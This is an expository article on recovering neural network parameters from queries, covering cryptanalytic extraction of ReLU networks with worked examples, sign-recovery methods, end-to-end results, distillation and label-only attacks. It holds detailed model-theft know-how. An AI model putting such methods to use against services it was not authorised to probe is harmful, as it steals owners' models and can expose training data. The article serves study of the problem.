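# Recovering neural network parameters from queries and physical measurements, and what leaked parameters reveal about training data

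## What it means to recover a network's parameters

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called its parameters. Companies that sell access to a network usually let customers send inputs and read outputs but keep the parameters secret. Parameter recovery means computing the parameters without access to the file that stores them, either from the network's outputs or from physical traces of the machine that runs it, such as its power draw, radiation and timing. It is as much a cryptography problem as a machine learning one. Because training fits the parameters to particular data, anyone who has them, however they got them, may be able to learn something about that data, in some cases down to the exact words.

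### Layers, weights and training

A neural network is a function f_θ(x), where x is the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and θ is the parameter vector, a list of every number set by training. The function is made up of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. Between layers, a fixed nonlinear function called the activation acts on each number separately. Most work on parameter recovery concerns one activation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). It computes max(z, 0) for each number z, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is one weighted sum together with its bias and activation. The architecture is the number of layers and the number of neurons in each.

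A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is small enough to write in full:

h₁ = max(2x₁ − x₂ + 1, 0)

h₂ = max(−x₁ + 3x₂ − 2, 0)

f(x) = 4h₁ − 2h₂ + 5

The network's parameter vector, θ = (2, −1, 1, −1, 3, −2, 4, −2, 5), has nine entries. On the input (1, 2), the hidden neurons output 1 and 3, and the network outputs 4 − 6 + 5 = 3.

Training sets a network's parameters θ. It starts from random values and uses a loss function L to measure how far the network's outputs on a batch of examples are from the right answers. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing θ with θ − η∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η is the step size. This is gradient descent, and a training run repeats the step many times. Because the starting values and the batches are random, two runs on the same data end at different parameters. An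 outsider who retrained the network with the owner's data and code would therefore not get the owner's θ.

Owners have commercial reasons for keeping θ secret. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) points out that finding a good architecture and training recipe often costs more than the final training run, and that the data cost money too. A service that charges by the query also loses income to any customer who can run their own copy. Secrecy also helps security, because a spammer who has a spam filter's weights can search offline for messages that pass it. Leaked weights can also reveal training data. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) cites earlier attacks that used full access to a model to reconstruct recognisable faces or to extract credit card numbers from a language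 model.

People can also obtain a network's weights without calculating them. Some developers publish their weights, and Chinese developers in particular have embraced these "open-weight" models, as CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. An intruder or an employee can also copy the file. In either case, the only remaining questions are about the training data.

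### What the attacker can see

Researchers use the term "oracle" for a network that outsiders can query but not inspect. Oracles differ in how much they return. The table adapts Jagielski and colleagues' levels of access and adds two routes that bypass the query interface.

| Access | What the attacker gets | For a network that classifies handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | A number for every class, either a probability or the raw score behind it (the logit) | Ten numbers per image |
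| Top scores | The k likeliest classes with their scores | With k = 3, three digits and three numbers |
| Label only ("hard-label") | The winning class, with no score | "7" |
| Physical traces ("side channel") | Power, radiation or timing of the machine during the computation | A power trace of the chip for each image |
| The weight file | θ itself | Every weight and bias |

Attacks also differ in their other assumptions. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, for instance, assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any input, including meaningless ones, and sees outputs that the oracle computes in 64-bit arithmetic, a combination that few commercial services offer.

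### Four goals

"Stealing a model" can mean several things, and a result about one may have little bearing on the others. The least demanding goal is task accuracy, which requires a copy that is right about as often as the original. Fidelity requires the copy to give the same answers as the original, mistakes included, on some stated range of inputs. The two goals conflict wherever the original is wrong, because correcting its error makes the copy more accurate but reduces its fidelity.

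A stricter goal is a functionally equivalent copy, one that matches the original on all inputs or nearly all. Carlini and colleagues made this precise. Two networks f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

Pr_{x∈S} [ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The number ε is the error allowed in the output, and δ is the share of inputs on which the copy may exceed it. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the outputs may differ by more than 0.01 on at most one input in a billion. Setting δ to zero gives a worst-case guarantee, and setting both to zero requires a perfect copy. The choice of S matters as much as either number. Carlini and colleagues take S to be every input with coordinates between 0 and 1. For an image classifier, almost all of these inputs are noise, so a copy that matches the original only on photographs would fail the test.

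The last goal is to recover the weights themselves. Jagielski and colleagues call exact recovery of the parameters θ a "strawman", because many different parameter vectors produce identical outputs and an attacker cannot distinguish them with any set of queries. An attacker can at best find one of these vectors, which is what "parameter recovery" means in the technical literature.

Even functional equivalence is out of reach for some networks. Jagielski and colleagues prove that an attacker needs at least about pᵏ queries to copy certain networks with a single hidden layer of 3k neurons, where p is the number of values each input coordinate can take. These networks return zero except on a tiny fraction of the input space, which the attacker has to find by querying. For 8-bit pixels p is 256, so copying a network of thirty neurons can require 256¹⁰ queries, about 10²⁴. They also show that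 deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even when both sets of weights are known. These are worst-case results, so any efficient attack has to assume something about its target, and the practical question is whether trained networks satisfy that assumption.

### Why distillation is a different thing

The usual way to copy a model's behaviour is distillation, which means collecting the model's outputs on many inputs and training a new model on them. The new model has its own architecture and random initialization, and it ends up with different parameters from the original.

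In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from American models over millions of requests since at least late 2024. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, accepts distillation as a legitimate technique but objects to the scale, the use of proxies to get around regional restrictions, and the breach of terms of use. The agencies use the word "extraction" for collecting the models' text and training on it to reproduce capabilities such as reasoning and coding. The advisory lists twelve source models from four American developers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but distillation would not give DeepSeek the parameters of any of them.

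Distillation also falls short of a functionally equivalent copy, at least in the one experiment that measured the gap under conditions this favourable to the attacker. Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the owner's own training images, from a standard set of clothing pictures, and trained copies on the oracle's labels. The copies agreed with the original on 93.4% of test images, but on only 60.2% of inputs drawn uniformly at random. Using the same random starting values and batch order as the original raised these figures to 93.7% and 65.7%. The remaining disagreement came from tiny variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic. These percentages are for one small classifier with about 90% accuracy, and would differ for a larger or better-trained model. But training runs in general amplify small random differences, and more queries do not remove them.

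### Recovery up to symmetries

A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves every output unchanged. The nine-parameter network above has two kinds. The first swaps the two hidden neurons, along with their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights. The second doubles a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halves its outgoing weight. The table shows that both leave the output unchanged on two inputs. On the second input, (−1, 1), the first neuron is switched off.

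| Version | θ | Output at (1, 2) | Output at (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, −1, 1, −1, 3, −2, 4, −2, 5) | 4·1 − 2·3 + 5 = 3 | 4·0 − 2·2 + 5 = 1 |
| Neurons swapped | (−1, 3, −2, 2, −1, 1, −2, 4, 5) | −2·3 + 4·1 + 5 = 3 | −2·2 + 4·0 + 5 = 1 |
| First neuron doubled, outgoing weight halved | (4, −2, 2, −1, 3, −2, 2, −2, 5) | 2·2 − 2·3 + 5 = 3 | 2·0 − 2·2 + 5 = 1 |

Rescaling works because ReLU(ax) = a·ReLU(x) for every a > 0, but this fails for negative a. Flipping all the signs on the first neuron, including its outgoing weight, lowers the output at (1, 2) from 3 to −1 because it turns the neuron off at that input. An attacker can therefore ignore the size of a neuron's weight vector but has to get its sign right, which is one of the harder parts of recovering the parameters.

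For a whole layer, *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) gives the rescaling rule in matrix form. A diagonal matrix D with positive entries multiplies the layer's weights and biases, and D⁻¹ multiplies the next layer's weights on the right. The symmetries depend on the activation. Reordering neurons works for any activation, but continuous rescaling fails for some, such as the sigmoid and tanh, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes. Tanh has a sign-flip symmetry instead, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x).

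Many different parameter vectors compute the same function. A layer of 128 neurons can be ordered in 128! ways, about 4 × 10²¹⁵, and each neuron in a ReLU network can also be rescaled by any positive factor. Any of these equivalent vectors serves an attacker equally well, because the function is the same. But to measure how far the recovered weights are from the true ones, one must first put the neurons in the same order and on the same scale.

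Some ReLU networks have symmetries beyond the two standard ones. For example, if a neuron never switches on, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the network's output. Rolnick and Kording's *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) cites a proof that every architecture admits ReLU networks with only the two standard symmetries, and shows that networks with additional symmetries fill a region of parameter space with positive volume.

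### From Baum to Tramèr

The first query methods were meant to improve how networks are trained, not to steal them. Baum (1991), in *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries*, imagined a human expert answering the queries. His networks used threshold units, which output one of two values depending on which side of a plane the input lies. Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, explain that the procedure starts with two inputs that give different outputs, so some hidden unit's plane must pass between them. It queries the midpoint, keeps the half across which the output still changes, and repeats. Each query adds one bit of precision to a point on the plane. In n dimensions, n such points give n equations for the unit's weights. Baum proved that the method works for up to four hidden units. In five trials on random networks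 with 200 inputs and 200 hidden units, Baum and Lang found at least 197 of the planes each time. Later attacks on ReLU networks search along lines in much the same way for the points where a single neuron switches.

Robert Hecht-Nielsen posed the separate question of whether a network's outputs determine its weights at all. Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, answered it for tanh networks of any depth. Under mild conditions (for example, no weight is zero and no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value), the output function determines the architecture, weights and biases, up to reordering neurons and flipping signs. Fefferman and Markel sketch the proof in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*. It extends the output function to complex inputs, where the function has singularities. The singularities from one layer accumulate around those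 from the layer before, so the number of levels of accumulation gives the depth, and the spacing gives the weights. The theorem assumes that the output is known exactly at every input, and it gives no method for recovering the parameters from finitely many rounded outputs.

Research on parameter recovery as an attack began with spam filters. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) considers a linear filter that returns only "spam" or "not spam". The attacker starts with a spam message and changes its features one at a time to match a legitimate message until the label flips. The attacker then moves close to the decision boundary and measures how far each feature must change to flip the label again, with larger weights requiring smaller changes. For continuous features, a polynomial number of queries recovers every weight to within a factor of 1 + ε, up to an overall scale. If features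 can only be present or absent, even deciding whether a given feature ever affects the label is NP-complete.

With scores, a linear model gives way almost at once. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked logistic regression, which has no hidden neurons and returns the probability f(x) = σ(w·x + β), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Inverting σ turns each answer into a linear equation:

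w·x + β = ln( f(x) / (1 − f(x)) ).

With d inputs there are d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and β. So d + 1 queries are necessary, and they suffice if the queried points do not all lie in one hyperplane. For example, if d = 2 and the service returns 0.2689, 0.7311 and 0.3775 for the queries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the right-hand sides are −1, 1 and −0.5. The first is β, and subtracting it from the others gives w = (2, 0.5). This solution is unique because the model has no hidden neurons to reorder or rescale.

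Tramèr and colleagues copied such models with 41 queries on average and at most 113, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than 10⁻⁹. They then attacked models on Amazon's commercial service, which they had trained in their own accounts to stand in for a victim's. Copying a digit classifier took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Their attacks still worked when a service returned labels without scores, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

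With a hidden layer, the equations are no longer linear. Tramèr and colleagues solved them approximately, using gradient descent to reduce the difference between the copy's outputs and the oracle's. For a network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 parameters, 2,225 queries gave 98.7% agreement on test data, and 11,125 queries, or five per parameter, gave 99.96%. Despite this very high fidelity, gradient descent can settle in a local minimum whose weights don't match the original network's under any reordering or rescaling.

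## Recovering a ReLU network from its numerical outputs

An attacker can recover a ReLU network more directly than by fitting a copy with gradient descent. The network's output, plotted against its inputs, is made of flat pieces that meet at creases, and each crease marks the inputs where one neuron switches on or off. An attacker who finds a crease and measures how sharply the output bends there can calculate that neuron's weights. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues built a complete attack based on this idea. They called it differential, after the cryptanalytic technique of comparing a cipher's outputs on pairs of slightly different inputs.

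Parts of the method came from earlier work. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) gave a procedure for networks with one hidden layer, assuming the oracle also returns gradients. According to Carlini and colleagues, Jagielski and colleagues then made it work in practice from outputs alone by estimating each gradient from pairs of nearby queries. Rolnick and Kording extended the theory to deeper networks, but their implementation recovered at most two layers and needed tens to hundreds of millions of queries.

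### One hidden layer, worked through

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 1) − ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 4)

The attacker knows that there are two hidden neurons but knows none of the network's parameters, and can query f at any point. The attacker first looks for a critical point, an input at which one neuron's weighted sum is zero. The output is locally linear everywhere else, so the attacker can find a critical point by moving along a line and looking for a change in the slope of f.

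Suppose the attacker searches the line x₂ = 0 from x₁ = −10 to x₁ = 10. Two nearby queries at each end give slopes of 0 and 5, so the line must cross at least one crease. Halving the interval repeatedly, as in Baum's method, would locate one. Carlini and colleagues use a shortcut. They extend the lines fitted to the outputs at each end and query the point where they meet. If the output there matches the lines' value, they accept the point as the only crease in the interval.

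In this example the shortcut fails at first. The two lines, y = 0 and y = 5x₁ + 6, meet at x₁ = −1.2, with a predicted output of 0. The oracle returns 0 there, but only because the output is still flat. Carlini and colleagues considered such false alarms pathological and did not encounter them in practice. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) adds a check that the slope changes at the candidate point, and x₁ = −1.2 fails it. The attacker then splits the interval at x₁ = 0, where the output is 2 and the slope is 6. In the left half, y = 0 and y = 6x₁ + 2 meet at x₁ = −1/3. In the right half, y = 6x₁ + 2 and y = 5x₁ + 6 meet at x₁ = 4. Both points pass the check, so the critical points are (−1/3, 0) and (4, 0).

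At each critical point x the attacker measures the second difference in a direction Δ, divided by the step size ε:

[ f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x) ] / ε

The second difference of a linear function is zero, so every neuron that is not at its switching point drops out. The neuron at its switching point is on for one of the two steps, +Δ and −Δ, and off for the other. If its row of incoming weights is a and its outgoing weight is v, the result is v·|a·Δ|. Three directions for Δ are enough here.

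| Critical point | Along (1, 0) | Along (0, 1) | Along (1, 1) | Row, up to sign and scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1/3, 0) | 6 | 2 | 4 | (3, −1) |
| (4, 0) | −1 | −2 | −3 | (1, 2) |

The first two measurements give the relative sizes of each neuron's weights, 3 to 1 for one neuron and 1 to 2 for the other. Because of the absolute value, they don't show whether a neuron's two weights have the same sign. A third measurement, along the combined direction (1, 1), does. At (−1/3, 0) it is 4, which is 6 − 2, so the weights have opposite signs. At (4, 0) it is −3, the sum of −1 and −2, so the signs agree. In a network with 784 inputs, each neuron requires measurements along 784 single directions and 783 combined ones.

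Each neuron's weighted sum plus its bias is zero at its critical point, so we can solve for the bias. For the first neuron, 3·(−1/3) − 0 + b = 0, so b = 1. For the second, 4 + 0 + b = 0, so b = −4.

One sign per neuron, shared by its weights and bias, is still unknown. A wrong sign changes the network's function, unlike a wrong scale. For every t, ReLU(t) = ReLU(−t) + t, so the first neuron's term 2·ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 1) equals 2·ReLU(−3x₁ + x₂ − 1) plus the linear function 6x₁ − 2x₂ + 2. Linear functions have zero second differences, so the row (3, −1) with bias 1 and the row (−3, 1) with bias −1 give identical measurements at every critical point.

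In a network this small, two more queries per neuron are enough to determine the sign of its row. A unit step in the direction (2, −1) changes the first neuron's sum by 7 and doesn't change the second neuron's sum. From (−1/3, 0), a step of ε in this direction raises the output by 14ε, and a step the other way doesn't change it. So the first neuron is on where 3x₁ − x₂ + 1 is positive, and its row is (3, −1). For the second neuron, the attacker uses the direction (1, 3), which doesn't change the first neuron's sum. From (4, 0), a step of ε in this direction lowers the output by 7ε, and a step the other way doesn't change it, which confirms that the second neuron's row is (1, 2).

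The output layer has no ReLU after it, so the attacker can solve for its weights and bias directly from queries already made. At (−10, 0), (0, 0) and (10, 0), the hidden neurons output (0, 0), (1, 0) and (31, 6), and the oracle returned 0, 2 and 56. The output bias is therefore 0 and the outgoing weights are 2 and −1. If the attacker had the first neuron's sign wrong, an output layer fitted to the same three outputs would predict 2 at (4, 0), where the oracle returned 26. Carlini and colleagues use such contradictions to find signs in deeper networks.

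### Removing a layer and repeating

Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and repeat the attack on the remaining network, which has one layer fewer. Carlini and colleagues describe this as peeling off the layer. Repeating the attack introduces three complications that do not arise with a single hidden layer.

A search along a line finds a mix of critical points from all layers. A first-layer neuron's crease is straight, so the attacker calculates the same row from any point on it. A deeper neuron's crease bends where it crosses the crease of an earlier neuron. For example, a second-layer neuron that adds the two hidden values above has slope (3, −1) + (1, 2) = (4, 1) where both first-layer neurons are on, and (1, 2) where only the second is on. In a layer of ordinary width, many neurons contribute to each slope, so two critical points of a deeper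 neuron rarely give the same row. Carlini and colleagues therefore run the first-layer calculation on every critical point and keep the rows that appear more than once.

The attacker also can no longer change one hidden value at a time, because any change to the input changes many of them together. The attacker instead takes second differences in many random input directions, uses the known layers to calculate how each direction changes the hidden values, and solves the resulting linear equations for the neuron's weights.

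Even then, about half the neurons in the previous layer are off at any given input, and their outgoing weights have no effect there. Each critical point therefore gives only part of a row. Suppose the true row is (2, −4, 1, 6, 3). One critical point might give (1, −2, 0, 3, 0) and another (−4, 8, −2, 0, −6), each on its own scale, with zeros where the earlier neuron is off. The first two entries have the same ratio in both, which suggests that the two partial rows belong to the same neuron. Rescaling and merging them gives (1, −2, 0.5, 3, 1.5), the full row up to scale. The attacker fills any remaining gaps by following the neuron's crease through the input space until the earlier neurons whose weights are missing switch on.

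Rounding errors grow from layer to layer. Without refinement, the method recovers first-layer weights to about one part in a million, but by the second layer the error is around 10⁻⁴, which can prevent recovery of the third. Carlini and colleagues therefore refine each layer before moving on. They use the approximate weights to calculate inputs where a neuron should switch, search a short distance around each for the true critical point, and use those points to solve again for the neuron's weights and bias. This second solution uses no second differences and cuts the relative error in the weights from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ or better.

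### What the attack assumes, and the results of 2020

The table gives the reason for each of the attack's assumptions.

| Assumption | Why the attack needs it |
|---|---|
| Known architecture | The attacker must know how many neurons to look for in each layer |
| Arbitrary real-valued inputs | The search leads to inputs that look like noise, and the steps around them are minute |
| Full scores | A second difference needs the output's value, not only the winning class |
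| 64-bit arithmetic | Subtracting nearly equal numbers magnifies any rounding |
| ReLU activations | Smooth activations have no critical points |

Carlini and colleagues regard only the last as fundamental. The attack also works on variants of ReLU with sharp bends and on convolutional layers, because a convolution is a matrix multiplication with a particular structure. They write that returning only labels or adding noise to the outputs would "easily break" the attack as presented, though researchers have since found ways to recover parameters from labels.

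Their largest network had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and 100,480 parameters. They recovered it in under an hour with 2^21.5 queries, which is about three million, or 30 per parameter. After they matched the order and scale of the neurons to the original, the largest error in any weight was 2^−29.4, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. The table compares some of their results with those of earlier methods on the same networks.

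| Inputs, hidden layers, output | Parameters | Method | Queries | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784, 128, 1 | 100,480 | Jagielski and colleagues | 1.2 million | 0.29 |
| 784, 128, 1 | 100,480 | Carlini and colleagues | 3.0 million | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10, 10, 10, 1 | 210 | Rolnick and Kording | 4.2 million | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10, 10, 10, 1 | 210 | Carlini and colleagues | 66,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
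| 10, 20, 20, 1 | 420 | Rolnick and Kording | 34 million | Failed in ten attempts |
| 10, 20, 20, 1 | 420 | Carlini and colleagues | 140,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 80, 40, 20, 1 | 4,020 | Carlini and colleagues | 370,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40, 20, 10, 10, 1 | 1,110 | Carlini and colleagues | 230,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |

On one hidden layer, the new attack was more precise than Jagielski and colleagues' but used more queries. On two hidden layers, it was more precise than Rolnick and Kording's and used fewer queries. But with more than one hidden layer, the missing signs kept Carlini and colleagues from going beyond 4,020 parameters.

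### Why the signs took exponential time

In the worked example, the attacker found each sign by moving one neuron's sum while holding the other's still. This requires as many independent directions of movement as the layer has neurons. A deep layer rarely has enough, because changes to the input reach it only through the earlier neurons that are on. Canales-Martínez and colleagues measured this on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An attacker who starts from a random input can move the outputs of the first hidden layer in about 127 independent directions, those of the second in about 80, and those of the fourth and later layers in about 68. These are far fewer than 256, so the attacker generally can't move one sum alone. The method works on every layer only if each is roughly half as wide as the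 one before.

For other networks, Carlini and colleagues resorted to trying every combination of signs in the layer. They first followed the crease of a neuron in the next layer and collected a varied set of critical points on it. If the signs are right, the layer's outputs at all those points satisfy a single linear equation, which sets the next neuron's weighted sum to zero; if they are wrong, there is almost certainly no such equation. Testing each combination on these points takes no new queries, so the number of queries stays modest. But a layer of d neurons has 2ᵈ combinations, or about 10⁷⁷ for 256 neurons.

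### Finding the signs in polynomial time

Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with three methods, each suited to different layers. The number of steps each method takes grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

The simplest solves for all the signs in a layer together. At some input x, let c be the vector of effects that the layer's neurons have on the output. A neuron that is off has no effect, so its entry in c is zero. A small step Δ changes the neurons' sums by amounts y, which the attacker can calculate up to a sign per neuron, and the output changes by c·y. In the worked example at (0, 0), steps along the two inputs give

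3c₁ + c₂ = 6

−c₁ + 2c₂ = −2

so c = (2, 0). The first neuron is on at the origin and the second is off. The rows (3, −1) and (1, 2), with their biases, give sums of 1 and −4 there, so both signs are right. Had the attacker guessed (−3, 1) with bias −1, the sum would have been −1 for a neuron that is on, and the sign would have to be flipped. For a layer of 256 neurons the method takes 257 queries. It needs as many independent directions as neurons, though, and in the CIFAR-10 network it worked only for the first two layers.

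For the middle layers, the attack uses a technique called the neuron wiggle. The attacker starts at a critical point of the target neuron and takes the small step that changes the neuron's sum the most, then takes the opposite step from the same point. The target contributes to the output only on the side where it is on, so the output should change more on that side. Other neurons contribute on both sides and can make the comparison misleading. At (4, 0) in the worked example, where the second neuron is the target, a step along (1, 2) changes the output by −3ε, with −5ε coming through the second neuron and +2ε through the first. The opposite step changes it by −2ε, through the first neuron alone. The first change is larger in magnitude, so the attacker picks the right sign. If the first neuron's outgoing weight were 3 instead of 2, the changes would be −2ε and −3ε, and the attacker would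 pick the wrong sign.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues deal with such errors by testing 200 critical points per neuron and taking the majority result. This works because in a deep network a neuron's effect on the output varies from one critical point to another. It fails for some neurons in the last hidden layer, where each neuron's effect is the same everywhere, so for that layer the researchers measure each effect once by a second difference. Every ordinary query then gives a linear equation for the unknown signs.

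Canales-Martínez and colleagues put the total time for recovering the signs in all eight layers of the CIFAR-10 network, which has about 1.2 million parameters, at about half an hour on a 256-core computer. The wiggle alone got ten of the 2,048 signs wrong, all with close votes, and the two algebraic methods got every sign right in the layers where they applied. The researchers describe the overall method as the first polynomial-time algorithm for extracting the parameters of deep ReLU networks. However, they did not run the earlier stage of the attack on this network. They took every neuron's weights as already known up to sign and scale, and recovered only the signs.

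### The harder problem of the weights

*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) combined the two stages, recovering the rows and finding their signs, in one program. With the wiggle, finding signs took as little as 0.002% of the total time on larger networks, and recovering the rows took almost all the rest. On a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each, trained on MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits), a 36-hour attack on the fourth hidden layer recovered 6 of its 16 neurons, and an equally long attack on the eighth recovered none.

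Foerster and colleagues also found that the wiggle was less reliable than it had seemed. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had expected that testing more critical points would correct the few wrong signs. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, the votes stopped changing after about 15 points, and for some neurons the result was wrong. These neurons tended to have weights close to those of others in the layer, so no small change affected one without affecting the rest. A single wrong sign prevents the recovery of the next layer. Foerster and colleagues suggest trying both signs for each doubtful neuron and keeping the combination that allows the next layer to be recovered. They found at most ten doubtful or wrong neurons, which gives up to 1,024 combinations, but the number doubles with each additional such neuron.

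*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) traces the breakdown of row recovery after the third hidden layer to two faults in the 2020 procedure that do not depend on computing speed.

One problem is a shortage of equations. Suppose that, at a critical point of a third-layer neuron, three second-layer neurons are on but only two first-layer neurons are. Every change to the input reaches the second layer through those two, so the measurements give only two independent equations for three unknown weights. The original procedure still returns an answer, which is usually wrong. The deeper the layer, the more likely that some earlier layer has too few neurons on. In the fourth layer of one network with eight neurons per layer, only about 6% of critical points gave a unique solution. Liu and colleagues instead keep the whole set of possible rows from each point. Two points on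 the same neuron's crease give two such sets, and the true row, up to scale, must lie in both. Intersecting these sets in pairs let them use at least 90% of the critical points in that network. They accept an intersection only when there are more equations than unknowns, because sets from different neurons then almost never meet.

The other fault is in the rule for telling layers apart. Carlini and colleagues assumed that a deeper neuron would almost never give the same row twice, but it can if the same neurons are on in all the layers in between, because those layers then act as one fixed matrix. In narrow networks this happens often enough to fill the results with spurious neurons. Liu and colleagues test each critical point by calculating where its crease should continue, given the layers already recovered, and checking up to 100 such places with the oracle. If the crease has bent where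 no known neuron explains it, the point belongs to a deeper layer. They then discard groups of matching rows that are small or that match many of the rejected points. The problem is smaller in wide networks, because two inputs seldom have the same neurons on. With 256 neurons per layer, only 3 of 189 groups found for the fourth layer came from deeper layers. However, wide networks have so many critical points that comparing them takes a long time.

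Liu and colleagues recover the signs by combining the two general methods. They start with the neurons that the wiggle identifies as off with the most confidence and set their effects to zero in the system of equations, continuing until the equations can determine the remaining signs. On the 1.2-million-parameter network, with the earlier layers given, this found every sign, while the wiggle alone got 15 wrong with a limited number of critical points.

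### How far trained networks have been extracted end to end

An end-to-end attack starts with only the architecture and the oracle, and uses its own imperfect results for each layer to attack the next. Most of the large numbers above do not come from attacks of this kind. The difficulty also depends on the training data, and networks trained on random data are easier to attack. Foerster and colleagues write that all of the 2020 tests used such networks, although Carlini and colleagues describe their 100,480-parameter network as trained on MNIST digits. The multi-layer results, which are the relevant ones here, came from small networks trained on random data.

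Networks trained on real data are harder to extract because more of their weights are close to zero and some neurons rarely switch on, which makes their critical points difficult to find. Foerster and colleagues compared two networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, one trained on random data and the other on digits. Recovering the second layer's rows took about two minutes on average for the first network and over an hour for the second. Another digit network that differed only in its random seed took eight minutes, so chance also plays a large part. They extracted an MNIST network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes. For an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, the third layer alone took about 19 hours.

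Liu and colleagues then ran the whole attack on three much deeper trained networks, each with eight very narrow hidden layers.

| Network | Layers recovered | Inputs unaffected by missing weights | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 neurons per layer | All | 73% | 930 million | 19.5 hours |
| MNIST, 8 neurons per layer | All | 75% | 300 million | 1.8 hours |
| MNIST, 16 neurons per layer | Stopped at the seventh | – | – | – |

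Liu and colleagues recovered more than 99.6% of the weights that can affect the output in the two networks they extracted fully. This figure overstates the attack's success, because most of the weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. The CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 inputs and therefore 24,576 first-layer weights, but only 64 weights between each pair of hidden layers. The attack missed up to 15% of the weights that can affect the output in the deeper layers. For this reason, they also report coverage, the share of inputs on which no missing weight has any effect. They estimate it on random inputs with coordinates between −1,000 and 1,000, a far wider range than the values in any image. On about three quarters of these inputs, the copies' outputs were within 0.04% of the original's for CIFAR-10 and within 0.003% for MNIST.

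More queries would recover some of the missing weights, but not all. If every critical point of a neuron lies where a particular earlier neuron is off, the attacker can't detect the weight between them from second differences, even though both neurons may be on for other inputs. One such weight in the seventh layer of the smaller MNIST network was in use on 11% of inputs and contributed to the drop in that layer's coverage to 76%.

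With 16 neurons per layer, accumulated rounding errors stopped the attack. In the seventh layer, Liu and colleagues recovered only 12 of 16 rows, at low precision, and could not find the signs. When they gave the attack perfect copies of the earlier layers, it recovered at least 93% of the relevant weights in every deeper layer of the same network. They name floating-point precision as the main remaining limit on the end-to-end attack.

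*Beyond Scalar Probes* proposes using all of the network's outputs, which the oracle already returns, to recover rows more precisely without extra queries. Earlier attacks use only one output, but when a neuron switches, the slopes of all the outputs change in proportion to the same row. If the worked example had a second output with an outgoing weight of −5 from the first neuron, the slopes of the two outputs would change by (6, −2) and (−15, 5) across that neuron's crease. Each change is a multiple of (3, −1), with its own rounding error, so combining them gives a better estimate of the row than either alone. The gain was clearest in 32-bit arithmetic. The experiments concern the accuracy of individual recovered rows, so it is still unknown whether the method would extend an end-to-end attack to deeper or wider networks.

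Results from other settings are on a similar scale. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes extracting trained networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons from labels alone. The extracted networks agree with the originals on over 98% of random inputs. Some experiments on larger networks give the attacker information an outsider would not have. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), Biswas, Ojha and colleagues state that their experiments read the target's gradients, hidden activations and true weights.

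## Recovery when outputs are cut to labels, rounded or defended by training

Nearly all the attacks in the previous section need the network's scores, usually to 64-bit precision. The owner can withhold the scores by returning only the winning class, or make them less precise by rounding them or adding random noise. Owners can also train a network so that its neurons are hard to tell apart, or watch for customers who send unusual queries. Researchers have found ways around most of these defences, but the new attacks often need far more queries, and those that recover all the parameters have so far worked only on small networks.

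### Labels only

Tramèr and colleagues showed that labels alone are enough to copy a model without hidden layers. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first label-only attack on networks with hidden layers. It recovered networks with up to 100,000 parameters in several hours on a single processor core.

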